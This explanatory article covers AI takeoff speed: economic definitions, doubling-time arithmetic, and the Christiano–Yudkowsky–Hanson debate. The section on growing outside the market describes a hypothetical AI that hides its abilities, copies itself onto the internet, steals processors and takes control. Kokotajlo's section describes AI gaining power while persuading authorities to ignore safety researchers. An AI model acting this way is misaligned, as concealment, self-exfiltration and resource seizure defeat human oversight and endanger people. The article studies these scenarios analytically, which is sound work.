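# Whether economic gains from advanced AI come smoothly or suddenly, and what that means for takeoff speed

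## What takeoff speed and economic growth mean

In discussions of AI, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People who expect a takeoff disagree about its pace. Some think AI will raise world economic growth for years before the most powerful systems exist, so ordinary statistics would give advance warning. Others expect those statistics to look almost normal until an abrupt break. The dispute is partly about AI itself and partly about how a new technology turns into economic output and how fast output can grow once machines do the work.

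Takeoff speed affects how well people can prepare. In a slow takeoff, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people would notice the change early, could study AI systems slightly weaker than humans, and could involve governments, while many firms and states competed over the result. In a fast takeoff, people would have little warning. They would need to have safety techniques ready before they could test them on the systems they were meant for, and whoever built the first such system might control what followed.

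### Output, growth rates and productivity

Gross world product (GWP) is the market value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). An AI system can become far more capable without adding to GWP if nobody yet pays for its work, although its owner's spending on a new data centre does count.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. For a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by g. The figures below instead assume annual compounding.

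| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The shortcut and the table give nearly the same doubling times at low growth rates but different ones at high rates. At 100%, the shortcut gives about eight months, because growth that compounds continuously at that rate multiplies output by 2.7 in a year.

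World GDP grows about 2.8% a year, based on the 25-year doubling time given in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Explosive growth* usually means growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Some economists define it differently. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper, uses the term for growth that is faster than exponential, whatever the rate. By that definition, an economy growing at 3% can be explosive if its growth keeps speeding up, while one growing at a steady 40% is not.

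Exponential growth has a constant rate, so every doubling takes the same time. If the rate rises, each doubling is shorter than the last. Suppose an economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into sixteen years, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation gives infinite output. But growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows for AI capability. This happens if the doubling times shrink more slowly, such as eight years divided by one, by two, by three, by four, and so on, because their sum has no limit. Ord adds that nobody in the field seems to expect a real infinity. The equation may fit a long stretch of growth before some limit that it leaves out takes over.

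Output can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with (economists call these capital), or because the same people and machines produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the name for growth of the last kind, the part that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Economists compute it as a remainder. If capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds, then roughly

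growth of output = growth of TFP + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour.

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 for TFP. AI could add to any of these three terms. An AI system that finds a better way to make steel raises TFP, a robot is capital, and software that does a clerk's job acts as extra labour, even though accountants record the computers it runs on as capital.

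### Fast growth and discontinuities

A *discontinuity* is a jump far ahead of what the earlier trend predicted. Growth of 100% in a year is fast, but it isn't a discontinuity if output grew by 80% two years before and by 90% the year before. A discontinuity can also be small. If an economy that normally grows by 3% a year gained an extra 10% of output within one week, it would get a little over three years of normal growth at once.

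Continuous change can still be too fast to handle. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress in a model by the AI researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. In the model, AI can go without any sudden jump from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

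Yearly statistics don't show whether growth was smooth or sudden. A 30% annual rise in gross world product (GWP) could come from twelve months of steady growth or from one extraordinary week.

### Two definitions of takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort people and machines put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, and to rise faster still after *crossover*, the point beyond which the system's own work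 drives most of its improvement. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that he could not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* disputes the argument and says its most controversial step is the claim that a human-level system would soon reach crossover.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic output. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces his definition, under which takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expects this order because he thinks somewhat weaker AI will come first and will already be very useful, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about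 a third.

The test requires the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, every growing economy would pass, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it also doubles. Output must grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth.

Two hypothetical growth paths show that a takeoff can be "fast" in Christiano's sense and still come with warning, or "slow" and still involve rapid growth. In the first, output grows by 3%, 3%, 10% and 30% in successive years and then by 100%. Output rises by only 52% over the four years before the 100% year, so the takeoff is fast, even though growth had already reached ten times its old rate a year earlier. In the second, growth in the four years before the 100% year is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Output more than doubles over those four years, so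 the takeoff is slow.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched estimates of GWP going back into prehistory for exceptions to the rule, meaning any doubling that came without an earlier one at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling on record that took 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception on these estimates. The evidence for the two exceptions is thin, because figures for output in 10,000 BC are sparse guesses, and AI Impacts marked its own spreadsheet as temporarily wrong in May 2020. The estimates suggest that a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would be very unusual, though perhaps not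 unprecedented.

Bostrom and Christiano use "slow" for very different lengths of time. If world output doubles over four years and then doubles again in the next year, the transition takes five years. Christiano would call that slow. Bostrom would call it moderate, and a transition he considers slow would last at least several times as long. They also measure different things, machine intelligence for Bostrom and world output for Christiano. In arguments about economics, "slow takeoff" usually has Christiano's meaning.

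### Capability, output and one project's share

Arguments about takeoff speed often conflate three questions: whether AI capability rises smoothly, whether total output rises smoothly, and whether one AI project's share of output jumps. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* separates the first two by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it has little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy, so GDP changes fast even though technology advances gradually.

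A hypothetical world shows how all three answers can vary. Its output normally grows by 3% a year. The best AI systems can do 70% of the steps in running a factory, then 80% a year later, then 90%, then all of them. Until AI can do every step, each factory still needs a full shift of people, so AI adds almost nothing to output. Once it can, factories run unattended through the night, and world output rises by 30% within the year.

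Capability in this world rose by the same ten points every year, but output jumped by roughly nine years' worth of normal growth. Neither curve shows how the gain was divided among developers, which determines any one project's share of world output. If ten developers finished together and split the gain equally, each ended up with a little over 2%. If one developer finished well ahead and kept the whole gain, its share rose from almost nothing to 23%.

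Suppose instead that a single developer leaps from 70% to 100% overnight, but refitting the world's factories takes fifteen years. Capability jumps, but the same 30% gain in output is spread over those years, so growth rises only from 3% to just under 5%. The developer's share climbs slowly, if rivals do not catch up in the meantime.

A version of this second story has serious defenders. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even AI that is superhuman in every area might not speed up technology by much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

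A jump in one project's share of world output is much harder to achieve than fast growth. To go from 0.1% of world output to half of it, a project has to double about ten times relative to everyone else. That would take a decade at one doubling a year, and doing it within a year would require doubling every five weeks. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that this could happen. *Superintelligence 6* reports that his review of Bostrom's book again attacked the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Someone can share Hanson's doubt and still expect very fast growth, as long as it comes from many projects together.

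Evidence about capability comes from test results and trials of AI systems, evidence about output comes from national accounts (though some writers object that GDP misses the changes that matter most), and evidence about shares comes from company revenues. A smooth trend in one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

### The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. Chan and colleagues define the term as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems that are good at AI research act as extra researchers and help build better systems, which add still more research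 capacity. Once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. This feedback loop can be fast in software because a developer can use an improved system almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Diminishing returns to research, limited computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and time-consuming processes such as training runs of three months or more can all slow the loop. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but were probably approaching it.

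Weak loops of this kind already exist. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes web search 10% faster and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the company's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The size of the loop matters more than its existence. This one has little effect because searching is a small part of the staff's work, but a tool that did nearly all of its makers' work could change the pace entirely.

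An *industrial explosion* is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion: rapid growth in output because robots and factories build more robots and factories. Today, factories can build more machines within a few years, but the number of workers who run them can't grow that fast. If AI did the cognitive work and robots did the manual work, factories could build their own workforce, and each round of production could enlarge the next. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), standard data on American industry imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) An intelligence explosion could happen without an industrial one, which would leave the world with highly capable software but about as many factories as before. An industrial explosion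 requires many capable robots, but it doesn't require AI far smarter than humans.

If output doubled every year, it would meet the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition. Whether a four-year doubling came first would depend on how much AI had added to the economy earlier, while people still did part of the work.

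## Two accounts of how a general AI would gain economic capacity

An AI system that could do almost any kind of work would still need chips, electricity and machines before it could change what the world produces. Its owners could buy these with the money it earned, as a growing company does. The system could instead make or take them with little help from the human economy. Christiano and Hanson expect AI to grow by trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, expects the system that matters most to skip trade almost entirely.

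### Growing by trade

The gradual account starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds it first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) adds that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast. He expected AI that could push growth to about 50% a year to arrive before AI that could push it to 100%, and thought the gap would probably be years, not months or decades.

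Profit gives investors a reason to fund each of these stages. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee this pay for the weaker system, and its earnings help pay for the next one. Adoption also speeds up gradually. Businesses are slow to adopt current AI and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so they should adopt systems of intermediate power at an intermediate speed.

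Christiano gave rough numbers for the boom in an online chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He estimated that the world then spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected those sums to grow into the trillions. He also estimated that Google already made up 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would make up 10% to 20%.

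On this route, AI companies sell services such as coding help, driving and research, and spend the proceeds on chips, power and more research. When Yudkowsky asked what AI could improve in a heavily regulated economy, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Control stays with the many people and firms that own the AI companies and their suppliers.

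The size of the industry also limits how far one developer can jump ahead. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, looked like a sudden leap. Christiano argues that programmers working alone had set the standard in computer Go until a large laboratory took it up, so plenty of cheap improvements remained. He thinks nobody could make a similar leap past an industry that had already spent trillions.

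Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He expects systems that are mediocre at the job to come before any that are great at it. AI might double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. This growth is explosive, but its beginning is visible. Christiano expects AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, and he guessed that it would then take around a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. If people and AI each produced half of some output at that point, doubling AI's half within a year would raise the total by 50%.

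Hanson's argument is about who would gain economic capacity. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts arguing about this. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.) In one post, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, sells almost nothing, and keeps its main gains to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

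The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart had understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have achieved much more even if he could have traveled through time to see modern software. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

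In such a community, each member's improvements help the others improve, so the whole economy tends to grow together. Hanson's 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* traces modern wealth to specialisation, because specialists who work near one another get much better at their trade. He thinks futurists forget this and imagine factories, colonies or AI projects as self-sufficient, like a small tribe. A project that cuts itself off keeps its secrets but no longer benefits from progress made elsewhere.

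In 2008 Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of its rivals. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' inputs narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth. The results were much less lopsided for farming and industry, mainly, Hanson thinks, because information leaked more. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

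The trade route fails if people can't or won't use the weaker systems. Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people avoided using AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. The route also needs time, because four years of fast growth can't happen if AI goes from promising prototypes to superintelligence in two. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if the crisis came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano replied that some of his important assumptions would have failed and that he wouldn't have much confidence in the forecast. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

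### Growing outside the market

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. (He gave the 5% from memory, and world output grows by closer to 3% a year after inflation.) In his view GDP tends to return to its trend because permits, politics and reluctance to change absorb most improvements. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would add very little while approval still took years. He thinks cleverness brings economic gains only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. Bitcoin resisted regulation for long enough to become worth a trillion dollars, whereas a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been illegal.

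Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a prototype well ahead of anything on sale. In one scenario he sketched, a laboratory lets an AI redesign itself, likes the result and gives it ten times the computing power. The improved system works out that humans exist and that it needs to hide its abilities from them. It builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals processors to run experiments, and becomes superintelligent there. He offered this as one possibility among many and warned readers not to treat his view as depending on it. He is more confident about the end point, an AI that can design its own production machinery, probably at molecular scale, and so never has to wait for the human economy.

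An AI on this route needs few customers. It takes computing power, builds its own means of production and ends up controlling everything. Its abilities might not show up in economic statistics as they grow. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal only 95% of what it was doing would do best to wait, and that one able to conceal all of it would act. Its developers might also keep quiet if demonstrating an unfinished system would attract unwelcome attention.

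Yudkowsky's reply to the Engelbart example explains why self-sufficiency matters to the argument. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%, because the other 99% still arrives at the outside world's pace. A team that made its own chips, power and software could apply each improvement across all of them. Yudkowsky guessed that nobody could take over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought a factory that could copy itself, sent back with a library of designs, might be enough.

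Speed can make a small lead decisive. Yudkowsky imagined researchers copying human minds into software that runs ten thousand times as fast as a brain. The copies would do about a year of thinking in fifty minutes, so a group that found an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals would have a year's head start. He didn't expect this particular future, and he conceded to the gradual side that a factory might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts, and that several countries could pass through those stages together. He also granted that design and debugging would take an immense amount of work even with perfect manufacturing.

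This route could fail at several points. An AI in a data centre starts out dependent on chip makers and power companies, and it has to replace or control them to become independent. Stolen processors give it somewhere to run but no way to make more. It also has to stay hidden throughout or move too fast for anyone to respond. Christiano adds that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems could have done nearly the same thing more slowly. If it could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done so first.

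### Whether weaker systems would find buyers

Both men expect the decisive system to have precursors, but they disagree about how much the precursors would be worth. Yudkowsky argues that an invention can have almost every part of its successor and still do very little of what the successor does. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

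Christiano would be surprised if a research budget produced something worth far more than the budget, though not by a tenfold return in a case picked for its success. He says that if the world can end out of nowhere, products that earn $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky blames regulation for the absence of such products. He also points out that competition can hold a seller's income far below the value of what it sells, so revenue could grow smoothly even if usefulness jumped.

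Christiano and Yudkowsky both made forecasts about Codex, a program-writing model that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to refute because it is so wide, but a smooth rise in AI revenue is still better evidence for Christiano's view, since he predicted one.

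Gradualists have since tried to turn this into a calculation. Suppose the abrupt account allows general AI to earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year before world output starts doubling annually, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be the last. Once revenue reached $100 billion, four of the six steps would have passed, and the abrupt account would have lost two thirds of its initial probability relative to an account that had predicted such revenue all along. Defenders of the abrupt account reply that they never made this forecast. They think AI still lacks a crucial ability, and their theory implies nothing about how well AI sells without it. Today's sales therefore don't count against the theory, but much larger sales would. If AI without that ability came to earn tens of trillions of dollars, it would have transformed the economy before the ability arrived,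 as the gradual account predicts.

*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* gives a newer version of the abrupt account, based on a future kind of AI that differs from today's language models. It argues that very little research would separate a seemingly irrelevant version of this AI from superintelligence. A commenter objected that Christiano's original points apply just as well to other kinds of AI. The new kind would presumably have a worse first version too, but it is unclear whether that version would last long enough, and work well enough, to earn anything.

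### Thresholds and chain reactions

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor k is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. After n rounds, there are kⁿ times as many neutrons as at the start. If k is 0.999, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 rounds. If k is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many. A tiny change in the pile can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. By analogy, an AI stops improving if each improvement leads, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement, and keeps improving if the average is slightly more than one. Yudkowsky concludes that a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

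The arithmetic supports a threshold, but it doesn't show that growth beyond it is fast. With k at 1.001, doubling takes 693 rounds. In a nuclear pile, each round takes a fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a day, doubling would take almost two years, and if it took a month, 58 years. An abrupt takeoff therefore needs either very short rounds or a k that climbs well above 1 soon after passing it. Software that rewrites software might provide both, but that claim needs separate evidence.

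*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons can be lost, but an AI keeps what it has discovered, so in a sense any AI that can keep finding improvements is already above the threshold. How fast it improves then depends on whether each discovery takes longer than the last because the easy ones are gone, or less time because the AI has become smarter.

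Yudkowsky argued for shorter intervals in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The density of transistors on a chip had been doubling every eighteen months, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected this to continue even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this rate depended on researchers who think at human speed. Minds that ran a million times as fast would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of hardware. He is right about the time spent thinking, but these minds would still have to wait for experiments and machinery, so the time per generation would shrink by much less than a factor of a million.

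Christiano's case also depends on AI being useful before it can do all of AI research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* agrees with him. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for certain problems, so there must be levels of ability that cover two thirds of research without covering all of it. The essay argues that a long period in which better AI brings no extra benefit, followed by superintelligence, is a specific prediction that needs its own evidence.

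### What human evolution shows

Christiano calls the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. With heavy caveats, the essay also compares the timing. The seven million years separating chimpanzees from humans, out of the 500 million since complex animals spread, correspond to about one year of the history of AI since 1955. If an AI on the level of a chimpanzee could not double world output, a one-year gap between it and human-level AI would mean a fast takeoff.

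Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for producing technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them far better at accumulating knowledge went unused for a long time. But AI developers look for usefulness directly. If a small change made a product ten times better, they would make it early, while the rest of the system was still weak.

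Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows about minds. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear plants. A modest number of genetic changes opened up a huge range of new skills at once. He concludes that some designs produce very general ability from a small addition, and that AI researchers could come across one, whatever they were aiming at.

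Christiano's reply weakens the analogy. Developers who want general ability will probably reach it earlier and in a cruder form than evolution did, which Yudkowsky called very plausible. But he objects to the further claims that a slow takeoff requires: that the crude form would be useful enough to double the world economy, and that four years would then pass before anyone built a much stronger one. During those years, developers could give it a hundred times more computing power. Nothing about chimpanzees shows how long the extra computing power would take to produce results, so the evolutionary example doesn't establish the most important interval.

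### Past inventions as evidence

Christiano thinks that, historically, a cruder version of a technology has normally come first and had almost as much impact, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. His examples include ships, computers and chess programs, which improved fairly steadily. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane. His other examples of sudden advances include fission weapons, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins).

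Yudkowsky and Christiano each chose examples that suited their argument. The two lists show that both patterns occur, but not how common either is. Yudkowsky had reviewed many of the same comparisons in 2013 and decided that they contradicted one another too much to settle anything, though he kept using them. Christiano's explanation for some of the exceptions suggests that jumps should become rarer in a field as more money goes into it. If so, AlphaGo is weak evidence about AI that costs hundreds of billions of dollars to develop.

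### Forecasts and bets

In 2022 Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky was much surer of his view, and in the 2021 exchange he called it "massively overdetermined" that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would not happen. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave such a slow takeoff a 69% chance in 2022, after a drop of about four points following the 2021 debate. In an informal survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). These shifts measure how persuasive the debate was to people who followed it, and the survey's respondents were not a representative sample of experts.

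Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because both expected existing trends to continue for some time. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky said that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario if it clearly came from widespread AI and not from recovery after a pandemic. But Yudkowsky would win the bet only if the catastrophe came first, and then he could not collect.

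Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a forecast they disagreed on, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher, and Christiano at first put it below 4%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from experimental models. Progress in mathematics had been faster than Christiano expected, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The result is much weaker evidence about economic output, because Christiano had said at the time of the forecast that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

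## When steady AI progress appears as a jump in output

Christiano's test measures total output, and AI begins as a tiny part of it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady AI progress can therefore leave total output almost flat at first and then raise it quickly.

### Adding AI output to human output

Suppose people produce 1 unit of output a year and never produce more, while AI produces a units. AI can replace people in any job, so total output is simply 1 + a. AI output multiplies by a constant m each year. Total output a year later is 1 + ma, which is exactly double if

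1 + ma = 2(1 + a), or a = 1/(m − 2).

The first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches that level. (If m is 2 or less, output never doubles in a year, because the human part stands still.) Four years before that, AI output was a/m⁴, so over those four years total output grew by a factor of

(1 + a)/(1 + a/m⁴).

The takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense if this factor is at least 2.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in the four years before | Total growth over those four years | Takeoff |
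|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 98% | Fast, barely |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 11% | 12.5% | Fast |

None of these paths has a discontinuity. In each one, AI output multiplies by the same number every year, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But in the tenfold case, people who watched only total output would see growth of 1%, then 11%, then 100%, then 500%.

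The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is at m ≈ 2.97. In his reply to the post, Christiano counted the tripling case as slow because human output would also be growing. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output in the tripling case rises by 119% in the four years before the doubling, and the dividing line moves up to about 3.2. A small difference in one growth rate can therefore change a takeoff from slow to fast.

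Christiano guessed that revenue from general AI was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year, a range that includes the dividing line. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all of it was for worlds close to that line. He gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt break. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) were about as divided. They gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance, within a range of 40% to 65%.

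The model assumes that m stays constant, but Christiano saw reasons it might not. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems could. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once that labour matched millions of workers, long before it matched the billions in the world economy. In the model, this might happen when a is around 0.001. If AI output tripled every year up to that point and grew tenfold a year afterwards, the one-year doubling would begin about two years later. Total output would have grown by only 12.5% in the preceding four years, the same as if AI output had grown tenfold a year all along.

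Other forces would lower m. Investment in AI can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Computers for experiments take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't halve the time needed for the same work.

### When people and AI make each other more productive

Adding human and AI output together leaves out complementarity, the extra output that people and AI get from working together. Christiano thought it was obviously massive in current AI use and that even a modest amount would slow takeoff considerably. One source is horizon length, the length of task an AI can complete on its own. If AI handles short tasks well and people are still better at long ones, each makes the other more useful. He gave roughly a 30% chance that this alone would be enough for an unambiguously slow takeoff.

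Suppose total output is 1 + a + √a, where people alone produce 1, AI alone produces a, and √a is a hypothetical bonus from combining them. When a reaches 1, total output is 3 instead of the 2 it would be without the bonus. If a triples every year, total output triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, whereas without the bonus it falls just short of doubling. The yearly growth in AI output above which takeoff counts as fast therefore rises from a factor of about 3 to about 4.3. If a grows tenfold a year, takeoff is still fast, because total output rises by only 37% in those four years. The bonus matters most early on, because √a is much larger than a when a is small. When a is 0.01, for example, AI adds 11% to output instead of 1%.

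One commenter on the post thought that complementarity was low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Under this law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast. The argument is presumably that fully automated teams would soon be so much faster than mixed teams that the benefit of combining people and AI would be unimportant. The commenter added that they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

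Christiano accepted that full automation might have big advantages. The disagreement is therefore about how much mixed teams produce before fully automated ones exist. Amdahl's law limits the gain from a mixed team, but a tenfold limit still leaves room for an economy to double several times. The commenter's conclusion needs the further claim that full automation follows soon after mixed teams become common. (If some human work is essential and hard to speed up, it can also hold total output down until machines take it over.)

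Whether output appears to jump also depends on timing. In one reading of Christiano's view that came up in the same discussion, AI is worth $9 billion a year and its value doubles annually. At that rate, it would take a little over thirteen years to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, which would leave plenty of time for output to rise visibly. Christiano suspected that the people who found slow takeoff hard to imagine were mainly those who couldn't easily imagine transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s.

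### The point of no return

Even a correct forecast of output might not give people warning of the risk from AI in time. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the date that matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. It could be the day a dangerous system goes into use, but he thinks it will more likely be a period in which humans gradually lose influence. He thinks it will probably come before world growth rises noticeably, to something like 9% a year or more.

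Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI, but different abilities might cause them, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to come together has to show that the abilities will arrive together and that the delays will be about equal. He sees little reason to believe either.

AI could become able to take power before it transforms the economy, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can transform the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be able to direct a political faction. Taking power could also be faster. Raising world output requires designing and testing products and building factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not even need to conquer anything.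 If only a small group of researchers is trying to stop it, it has to persuade those in power to keep ignoring them, and many respected people may already be saying that the safeguards work.

People could also pass the point of no return without an AI that pursues goals of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety rules. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI for themselves, and power would then shift even though little of the technology reached the market.

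Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output didn't clearly pick up until around 1850. A reply on the *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* page, apparently Christiano's, disputed this with population figures, a common stand-in for output before industry. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, that rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates of world population growth over that period are closer to 50 times.

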